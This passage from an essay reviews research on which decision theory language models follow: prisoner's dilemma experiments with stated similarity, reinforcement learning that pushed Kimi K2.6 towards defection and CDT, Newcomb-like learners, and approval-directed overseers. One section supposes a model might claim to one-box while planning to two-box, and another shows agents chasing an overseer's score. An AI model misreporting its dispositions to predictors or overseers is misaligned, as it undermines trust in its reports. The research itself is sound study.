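Kundu and colleagues tested more directly whether models respond to the strength of a correlation, as EDT requires. Nine models played a prisoner's dilemma in which each player gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0.

The researchers told the model to maximise its own points and said that the other agent's decision-making was X% similar to its own, where similarity meant how alike the two were in reasoning and reaching conclusions about the same strategic problem. They also told it that the other agent had the same information and that both agents were independently maximising their own points. X ranged from 0 to 100 in steps of ten. The model gave a probability for each move, and the researchers collected ten answers per prompt.

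A causal reasoner defects at every level. What an evidential reasoner does depends on how they read "X% similar". Suppose the other player makes the same choice with probability s and otherwise chooses independently, cooperating at some fixed rate. This fixed rate cancels out, and the advantage of cooperating is:

V(cooperating) − V(defecting) = 2s − 1

So EDT recommends cooperation above 50% similarity. This is the same rule as in Daley and Sadowski's model of magical thinking. Alternatively, suppose the other player makes the same choice with probability r and the opposite choice otherwise:

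V(cooperating) − V(defecting) = 2r − [r + 3(1 − r)] = 4r − 3

The threshold is then 75%. Both readings appear in the models' written reasoning, though the first was more common.

| Model | Cooperation as the stated similarity rises | Theory that predicts it |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.5 27B | Rises from 0% to 100%, and becomes complete somewhere between 60% and 80% similarity | EDT |
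| GPT 5.4 mini | Stays at 0% | CDT |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Reaches 70% at 80% similarity, then falls back to 0% | Neither |
| GPT-4o | Mixed at every level, rising slowly | Neither, without errors |

When the prompt didn't mention similarity, every model except GPT-4o defected nearly every time, so generosity doesn't explain why the six models in the top row cooperated. They switched to cooperating at about the level of similarity EDT recommends, given the two readings.

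Claude Haiku cooperated less when the other player was more similar to it, with the payoffs held fixed. Under EDT, greater similarity makes cooperating more attractive, so a player who cooperates at 80% similarity should also cooperate at 100%. Assuming each answer chose one move outright, Haiku cooperated in seven of ten answers at 80% and none of ten at 100%, a difference that chance alone would produce only about three times in a thousand. Doubt about the similarity doesn't seem to be the reason. In one answer at 100%, Haiku accepted that the other player reasons identically, and concluded that both would see that defecting is dominant and defect. An evidential reasoner would compare this outcome, worth 1 point, with both cooperating, worth 2.

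### Changing the payoffs and the wording

Multiplying all the payoffs by 3 or 10 made no real difference, as EDT predicts. Kundu and colleagues also increased what a player gains when the other cooperates, by 3 points in one version and 8 in another. How much this lowers EDT's threshold depends on the reading.

| Both cooperate / cooperate alone / defect alone / both defect | Threshold if the other player otherwise chooses independently | Threshold if the other player otherwise does the opposite |
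|---|---|---|
| 2 / 0 / 3 / 1 | 50% | 75% |
| 5 / 0 / 6 / 1 | 20% | 60% |
| 10 / 0 / 11 / 1 | 10% | 55% |

In the two new versions, Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma almost always cooperated once similarity reached a level somewhere between 10% and 30%. This fits the first reading well and rules out the second for these models. It is the study's best evidence for evidential reasoning, because the models responded to the payoffs and the correlation together. GPT 5.4 mini still always defected. When Kundu and colleagues set Gemini to reason for longer, its switch from defecting to cooperating became sharper, which brought it closer to the theory.

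Other changes should have made no difference to an evidential reasoner, but they affected some models' choices. Kundu and colleagues replaced "similar" with "different" or "dissimilar" and subtracted the percentage from 100, so that "80% similar" became "20% different". Gemini's choices hardly changed, and DeepSeek cooperated slightly less. Gemma now cooperated only when the difference was 0%, and Claude Haiku always defected. If Gemma understood "20% different" and "80% similar" as the same information, its choices fit neither theory. It may have understood them differently, since neither phrase specifies exactly how likely the players are to make the same move.

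Gemma also stopped following EDT's threshold when a third player joined. In this game, each player can put one point into a pot, which grows by half and is then split equally among the three. A player loses half a point by contributing and gains half a point for each other player who contributes, so EDT recommends contributing when similarity is above 50%, as in the original dilemma. Only Gemini contributed at high rates when similarity was 60% or more. DeepSeek and Gemma never contributed more than 42% of the time, and Claude Haiku never contributed at all.

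Kundu and colleagues point out that at 50% similarity, both of the other players will follow a player's lead only a quarter of the time. But the expected payoff in this game depends only on the average number of others who contribute, so how often both follow should not matter to an evidential reasoner. At 100% similarity, all three players would make the same choice, and each would get 1.5 points by contributing instead of 1.

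### When the similarity is only noise

In another version, Kundu and colleagues told the models where the similarity score came from. Some prompts said it came from a test of moral judgments, personality or decision theory. Others said that an external process had tossed coins or rolled dice for each player, and that the score was how often the results matched. Matching tosses or rolls are no evidence that two players reason alike, so EDT recommends defecting whatever the score is.

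Gemini and Claude Haiku cooperated at high scores even when the score came from coins or dice. DeepSeek and Gemma mostly ignored these scores, but when the score was 100%, DeepSeek still cooperated about 25% of the time and Gemma about 67%. Some people behaved similarly when they one-boxed against Naito and Shirado's random wheel.

The wording of the prompt partly explains this, however. After describing the coin tosses, the prompt still described the other agent's decision-making as X% similar and presented this figure as how similarly the two agents reason. A model that believed this and ignored the coins would be right to cooperate under EDT. The prompt included an instruction to think hard about how important the test was, so a careful reader should have noticed the conflict, but nothing in the prompt indicated which statement to believe. A fairer version would give only the number of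 coin tosses that matched.

The researchers also calculated real scores for five of the models, either from how often they gave the same answers on existing tests or from each model's ratings of another's answers. The scores were between 62% and 99%, except those for agreement on a very hard academic exam. The models then saw these scores and played each other. They did best, averaging 1.8 points per player, when the scores came from rating each other's explanations on a personality questionnaire.

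Four models that always cooperate and one that always defects would produce exactly this average, with the defector getting 3 points a game and the cooperators averaging 1.5. GPT 5.4 mini was among the five and had defected at every stated similarity, so something close to this probably happened. If so, the cooperators' mistake was about evidence, not decision theory. They took a high score on a personality test as a sign that the other player would make the same move, which was wrong for one of the players.

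### From stated answers to actions

The one-boxing tests only asked models what they would do. *Every Major LLM Endorses Newcomb One-Boxing* raises the possibility that a model's answer doesn't predict its behavior, and that the model might even benefit from lying. Someone who expects to face an imperfect predictor would like to be known as a one-boxer and then take both boxes. A causal reasoner therefore has a reason to say "one box" to anyone who might later help predict their choice. The tests give no sign that the models were lying, but they can't rule it out.

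In Kundu and colleagues' games, the model's answer was its move, so it couldn't say one thing and do another. But the points were worth nothing outside the game. A better test of action would give a model a practical task, such as negotiating a price with another copy of itself, without the familiar names or payoff tables.

A model's explanation of its choice isn't direct evidence of how it chose either. Kundu and colleagues had another language model check the written reasoning for 17 kinds of justification. Maximizing one's own payoff was important in all the models' reasoning, while helping both players was mostly absent. As similarity rose, more of the reasoning appealed to superrationality, the idea that players in the same position will reach the same decision and should choose with that in mind. This supports the evidential reading of their choices but isn't conclusive, because a model's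 choice can contradict its written reasoning. In Grok's answer about the $1,001 box, the calculation favored one act and Grok chose the other.

### Different answers from the same model

Models can also give conflicting arguments for the same prompt. At 80% similarity, Claude Haiku defected in one answer because defecting is dominant, and cooperated in another after calculating 1.6 points for cooperating and 1.4 for defecting. Gemma's answers at 60% split similarly. Kimi also gave both answers at 50% similarity, but this is consistent with EDT because the two moves are equally good there on the reading it used.

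Answers vary because a model chooses each piece of text at random, with more likely pieces chosen more often. If the person running it reduces this randomness, Haiku might give the same argument every time and seem to have a settled theory, even though the opposite argument was nearly as likely before. A fair description would give the share of answers that follow each theory under a particular prompt and setting. Ten answers give only a rough estimate of that share. A model that cooperates ten times out of ten might still defect in nearly a third of a much larger sample.

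When a group of people split their choices, we often can't tell whether the group contains two consistent types or many people who each choose at random. We can ask a single model the same question thousands of times, with no memory of its earlier answers, and measure how often it makes each choice. If half its answers use causal reasoning and half use evidential reasoning, the model resembles a divided group more than a person who gives both considerations some weight.

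This randomness also affects what a model should do when it plays a copy of itself. Suppose the model cooperates in 70% of its answers, and the copy draws its answers independently. They will make the same move 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). If the model knows its own rate, its move is no evidence about the copy's move, so EDT recommends defecting. If it doesn't know the rate, cooperating is evidence that the rate is high and that the copy will cooperate too, much as one student's choice is evidence about what other students do. FDT can recommend cooperating in both cases, because the same procedure sets the rate for the model and its copy.

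## Does training give an AI system a decision theory?

Language models can learn answers to Newcomb's problem from their training text, but companies also train them by reinforcement learning, which scores a model's answers and makes high-scoring ones more likely. Such training can teach a model to defect against copies of itself, as causal decision theory recommends, and can change which theory it calls correct. But the theory that training favors depends on how the trainers calculate the scores, and a trained model can still give conflicting answers.

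### Training Kimi against its copies

In August 2026, *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* reported an experiment on Kimi K2.6, a language model from Moonshot AI. The researchers trained Kimi on 32 prompts, each describing a one-round prisoner's dilemma against another instance of the same model reading the same prompt. In one, two vendors at a fair each either hold or cut their price. In another, both models write a haiku, and their points depend on which haikus mention a river. No prompt contained words like "prisoner" or "decision theory", but Kimi reliably recognized the game.

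| | Copy cooperates | Copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi cooperates | 1 | −1 |
| Kimi defects | 2 | 0 |

Half of the prompts used these points. In the other half, defecting against a cooperator earned 10 instead of 2.

Training took 70 steps. At each step, Kimi answered every prompt 16 times, and each answer's score was the average number of points it earned against the other 15. The training program then made answers that scored above their group's average more likely and those that scored below it less likely.

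Suppose a share p of the answers cooperate. In a large group, with the points in the table:

Cooperator's score = p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−1) = 2p − 1

Defector's score = p × 2 + (1 − p) × 0 = 2p

Group average = p(2p − 1) + (1 − p)2p = p

When a share p of the answers cooperate, defectors score p above the average and cooperators score 1 − p below it. If 90% cooperate, for example, cooperators score 0.8 and defectors 1.8, a gap of one point. In a group of 16, the gap is slightly wider, at 17/15 of a point, because no answer plays against itself. Training therefore favors defection at every step unless all 16 answers make the same choice, which leaves nothing to reinforce.

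As defection spreads, the average score falls towards zero. A model that always cooperated would score one point per game, so training makes Kimi worse at playing itself. But it makes Kimi better at playing any fixed opponent, because each update holds the other answers fixed and rewards whichever move scores better against them. A causal reasoner compares the two moves in the same way.

The result depends on scoring each player separately. If the researchers had scored each answer by both players' total points, cooperators would have scored 1 + p and defectors p, and the same method would have favored cooperation. But this wouldn't have been training in EDT, since a causal reasoner who wants the highest total also cooperates.

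A model that learns to defect in this game hasn't necessarily learned CDT either. Kimi's answers vary at random, so its copy may choose differently. If the copy makes the same choice with probability r, EDT recommends cooperating only when r is above 0.75, or above about 0.92 in the prompts with a 10-point payoff. A model that thinks its own rate of cooperation is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1 should expect a match with probability 2/3. The researchers point out that EDT then recommends defecting too.

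### What changed in Kimi's reasoning

The researchers published three of Kimi's answers to the prompt about the vendors. Kimi first worked out that slashing the price pays more whatever the other vendor does. It then considered that the other vendor was an identical model, described the problem as "a game where I choose for both of us" and switched to holding the price. It wavered several more times, and at one point allowed that slashing might be safer if randomness made the copies differ. It finally chose to hold.

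At step 35, Kimi weighed the same arguments and held again, but at step 70 it slashed. It still mentioned that the other vendor was the same model, but took this to mean that both would see that slashing is the better move. Claude Haiku gave much the same argument for defecting against a player that was 100% similar to it.

Three answers to one prompt can only illustrate the change. But Kimi already gave the causal argument at the first step, so training seems to have changed which argument it ended on, without having to teach it a new one. In general, the method can only reinforce choices that the model already makes some of the time, so if a model cooperated in every answer, there would be no defections to reward.

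### What Kimi said about the theories

To find out whether the effect went beyond the games, the researchers asked Kimi 1,000 times which decision theory is correct. It was 3.4 times as likely to name CDT after training as before. When it named something else, it mostly chose FDT or a closely related theory, and seldom EDT.

Kimi also answered the 130 attitude questions from DTBench. Twenty-four answers moved from agreeing only with EDT to agreeing only with CDT, and two moved the other way. The net change was about 32% of the answers that had agreed only with EDT, so most of those answers stayed the same. Kimi still got just under 90% of the benchmark's capability questions right, so training is unlikely to have simply confused it.

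Most of the 24 answers were about particular situations involving predictors, copies or several players. Only three were about abstract questions, as were both answers that moved towards EDT, so the benchmark shows almost no net change in Kimi's abstract views. The evidence for such a change comes mainly from questions that the researchers asked many times.

One benchmark question mentions that LessWrong users favored one-boxing by about nine to one in a 2013 survey, and asks whether the model, taking this into account, agrees more with EDT or CDT. The untrained Kimi answered "CDT" in 11.8% of 997 samples and the trained one in 25.4% of 998. The benchmark counted this question as unchanged because it used one answer from each version of Kimi, and both happened to be "EDT". Collecting one answer per question can hide a real shift or make a small one look like a complete reversal.

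The best reason to doubt that Kimi had acquired a settled theory is that, after training, it usually called cooperation in a twin prisoner's dilemma irrational, but not when the question mentioned people who recommend it. When asked whether cooperating is irrational, Kimi said yes in none of 20 answers before training and 18 of 20 afterwards. But when asked whether LessWrong recommends irrational behavior in the same dilemma, it never said yes, before or after training. Its reasoning included the fact that most of the forum favors cooperating, and ended in agreement with them.

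### Explaining the shift

Kimi may have generalized from the games to the reasoning that supports defection. It may also have learned a shallower association, since texts about the prisoner's dilemma often connect defecting with CDT, and a model trained to defect could come to favor the CDT label. Kimi was also told in four of the prompts that its choice had no direct effect on the other player's, which is how a causal reasoner would describe the game.

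To help separate these explanations, the researchers could train another copy of Kimi to defect against an opponent that tosses a coin, where CDT and EDT both recommend defecting. If that copy then endorsed CDT as often as the first trained one, the label would be the more likely explanation. The published results compare the trained Kimi only with the untrained one.

The researchers claim only to have shown that the effect is possible. They used a very simple environment and designed the experiment to make the effect easy to observe. They think companies are very unlikely to train models on games that so directly mirror the twin prisoner's dilemma. Similar pressures might arise when models learn to work with or compete against each other, and there could be far more training of that kind, but the push towards CDT would probably be weaker and noisier, and later training might easily override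 it. They have no good estimate of how large the effect would be in practice.

So far, more capable models have tended to agree less with CDT. When asked which theory is correct, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each named FDT in all 100 answers. In a comment on the post, one of DTBench's developers takes the trend as evidence that companies aren't yet doing much of the relevant kind of training. Training may instead make models act more like causal reasoners but leave what they say about the theories mostly unchanged. Testing this would require measuring actions and stated views in the same models.

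### Learners in a Newcomb-like environment

Researchers can trace how training leads to two-boxing more precisely in simpler learning programs. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies value-based learners, which keep an estimate of each action's reward, usually choose the action with the highest estimate, and sometimes try the others.

In a Newcomb-like environment, the reward depends on both the learner's action and its policy, which is the probabilities with which it chooses each action. Self-driving cars can face something similar. A careful car has fewer accidents, but once people know that a type of car is always careful, they may cut it off more often.

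In Bell and colleagues' version of Newcomb's problem, the opaque box holds 10 with probability p, which is also the learner's probability of one-boxing. The other box holds 5. The average rewards are:

One-boxing: 10p

Two-boxing: 10p + 5

The whole policy: p × 10p + (1 − p)(10p + 5) = 5 + 5p

The best policy is to always one-box, which earns 10 a round. But at any p, the learner finds that two-boxing earns 5 more than one-boxing, so it moves towards two-boxing and ends up earning 5. Bell and colleagues prove that if the learner keeps exploring and its estimates become accurate, it can settle only on a ratifiable policy, which here means two-boxing. A learner that stops exploring early could get stuck on one-boxing, because it never finds out what the second box would add.

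The theorem doesn't cover Kimi's training, which adjusted the probabilities of its answers directly. Bell and colleagues leave such methods to future work. But the calculation for Kimi's games leads to the same kind of result, because mutual defection is their only ratifiable outcome.

A different predictor can reverse the result. If it predicts each choice with 90% accuracy, one-boxing earns 9 on average and two-boxing earns 6, so an ordinary learner comes to one-box. The same program would then look like a causal reasoner with one predictor and an evidential reasoner with the other. *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* (Meyer, Feldmaier and Shen, 2016) reports that standard learning programs reached the "maximum expected utility solution" in Newcomb's problem, a label that usually means one-boxing.

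A learner that compares whole policies can also reverse the result. It would find that the average reward, 5 + 5p, rises with p, and would learn to one-box even when the predictor reads the policy. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) treats Bell and colleagues' theorem as a reason to evaluate policies more directly, and builds an agent for small Newcomb-like problems that plans for the worst case.

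### Learners that never settle

Some learners keep changing their policy. In Bell and colleagues' version of Death in Damascus, surviving is worth 10 and fleeing carries no penalty. The only ratifiable policy is to choose each city half the time. A learner that nearly always picks the city with the higher estimated value can't do this. It stays in Damascus until its estimate for Damascus falls below its estimate for Aleppo, then moves to Aleppo until the Aleppo estimate is the lower one, and keeps switching this way.

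A learner that randomizes its actions and becomes more decisive only gradually can do better. In another version, meeting Death in Aleppo is still worth 5, and the best policy is to go there two-thirds of the time. Simulated learners reliably found this policy if they became decisive slowly enough. But even gradual learners can fail, as in a three-action problem Bell and colleagues constructed, where the learner drifts away from the only ratifiable policy whenever it gets close.

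Bell and colleagues also simulated rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who plays each move with the same probability as the learner does. A win is worth 1 and a loss −10. The learners switched between moves in phases that grew longer and longer. Bell and colleagues believe that these learners never settle, but couldn't prove it.

An observer watching such a learner during one long phase could easily mistake it for an agent with a fixed policy. If its later choices contradicted the earlier ones, the observer might conclude that it follows neither CDT nor EDT, or look for a third theory to explain it. The learner's rule for updating its estimates would explain the choices in both phases, but that rule isn't a theory about which act is best.

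### When an overseer gives the score

In Kimi's training, the score came from the points each answer earned. A score can also come from an overseer, a person or program that judges what the agent does. In *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems*, Oesterheld (2019) asks which decision theory describes an agent that tries to get the highest possible score from an overseer. He finds that the answer depends on what the overseer looks at.

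In Newcomb's problem with the standard sums and a predictor that is right 90% of the time, the agent's own decision theory determines what it does if the overseer counts the money afterwards and uses the amount as the score. If the overseer sees only the choice, it has to estimate the money. An overseer that estimates the money using EDT scores one-boxing at $900,000 and two-boxing at $101,000. One that uses CDT assumes that the million is equally likely to be there either way, so it scores two-boxing $1,000 higher than one-boxing.

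| What the overseer looks at | Overseer's theory | Causal agent | Evidential agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The money | CDT or EDT | two boxes | one box |
| The choice alone | EDT | one box | one box |
| The choice alone | CDT | two boxes | two boxes |

When the overseer scores only the choice, even a causal agent takes one box if that earns the higher score, because its choice causes the score. It looks like an evidential reasoner to an observer who assumes it wants money, but it is following causal decision theory to get a higher score. So we can't tell which theory a trained system follows without knowing whether it wants the outcome or the score.

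After an agent one-boxes, an overseer who accepts CDT expects it to have received about $900,000, as an evidential theorist would, because causal and evidential theorists disagree only about what to choose. If the overseer honestly reports this estimate as the score, agents will learn that one-boxing scores higher. To get an agent to two-box, the overseer has to give scores that it doesn't believe are accurate.

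Oesterheld assumes an agent that already understands its situation and follows causal or evidential decision theory. He doesn't model how training would produce such an agent, and he leaves open which theory, if any, describes existing learning programs.

### Locating the theories in a causal graph

*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) offers a way to state exactly where the theories differ. A causal graph has an arrow from each variable to whatever it directly influences, so in Newcomb's problem the choice and the prediction each have an arrow to the payoff. A mechanised graph adds the rules that produce the choice and the prediction. The agent's decision rule has an arrow to its choice and another to the predictor's rule, because a good predictor bases its guesses on how the agent decides.

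In this graph, an evidential reasoner treats their choice as evidence about their decision rule, and therefore about the prediction. CDT cuts the arrow from the decision rule to the choice, while FDT intervenes on the decision rule.

Unlike CDT and EDT, FDT ignores what the agent has observed, such as the contents of a transparent box. MacDermott and colleagues call such an agent updateless, meaning that it picks the rule it would have wanted to commit to before seeing anything. They treat whether an agent is updateless as a separate question from how it calculates expected payoffs, and combining the answers to the two questions gives six possible theories.

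| Theory | Opaque box | Both boxes transparent and full | Twin prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | one box | two boxes | cooperate |
| CDT | two boxes | two boxes | defect |
| FDT that uses observations | one box | two boxes | cooperate |
| Updateless EDT | one box | one box | cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | one box | one box | defect |
| FDT | one box | one box | cooperate |

Updateless CDT would explain why a model one-boxes but defects against a copy, a combination that fits neither CDT nor EDT. Changing an agent's decision rule affects a predictor who reads that rule, but physically changing one copy's rule does not change the other's. FDT treats the two copies' rules as one, so it recommends cooperating. *Every Major LLM Endorses Newcomb One-Boxing* describes early trials in which models were less likely to cooperate with a copy than to one-box. If updateless CDT is the reason,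 those models should also leave the $1,000 behind when both boxes are transparent and full.

The three problems can't distinguish all six theories. In each problem, EDT recommends the same choices as the version of FDT that uses observations, and FDT recommends the same choices as updateless EDT. An experimenter can estimate the probabilities EDT needs by watching similar agents, and the probabilities CDT needs by assigning acts at random in a way the predictor can't foresee. MacDermott and colleagues point out that FDT still has no comparable method.

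### Changing a system to see how it decides

The graphs also suggest a test that MacDermott and colleagues don't discuss. An experimenter could change only one part of an AI system and see whether the system's choice changes. This is much harder with a person.

Suppose two models both defect against their copies in the game with 2 points for defecting against a cooperator. One is a causal reasoner, and the other is an evidential reasoner that puts the chance of a match at 60%, below the 75% at which EDT recommends cooperating. If the experimenter could find where each model represents the chance of a match and raise it to 95%, the evidential reasoner should start cooperating and the causal reasoner should keep defecting.

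It would be easier to state a higher chance in the prompt than to change the model's own estimate. Kundu and colleagues did something close to the former by varying the stated similarity. But the model's estimate may not match the chance stated in the prompt, or the model may repeat the usual answer to a familiar puzzle. Changing the estimate directly would avoid the first problem, provided that the experimenter found the right part of the model and the change didn't affect anything else.

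An experimenter could also edit the model's written reasoning. In Kimi's first published answer, for example, they could replace the passages about identical reasoning with a statement that the two vendors choose independently, and then let Kimi continue. If it held its price just as often as before, those passages probably didn't lead it to hold. Replacing unrelated passages of similar length would show how much any edit affects the choice.

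MacDermott and colleagues did not test an AI system. The Kimi experiment did intervene on a current model, but its training changed the model as a whole and did not isolate the model's estimate of a match or how it used that estimate. An experimenter might look for the estimate and not find one. A mentalist would then have a reason to deny that the model follows EDT, even if it cooperated whenever EDT recommends cooperating. Someone who accepts the as-if account could still use EDT to predict the model's choices.
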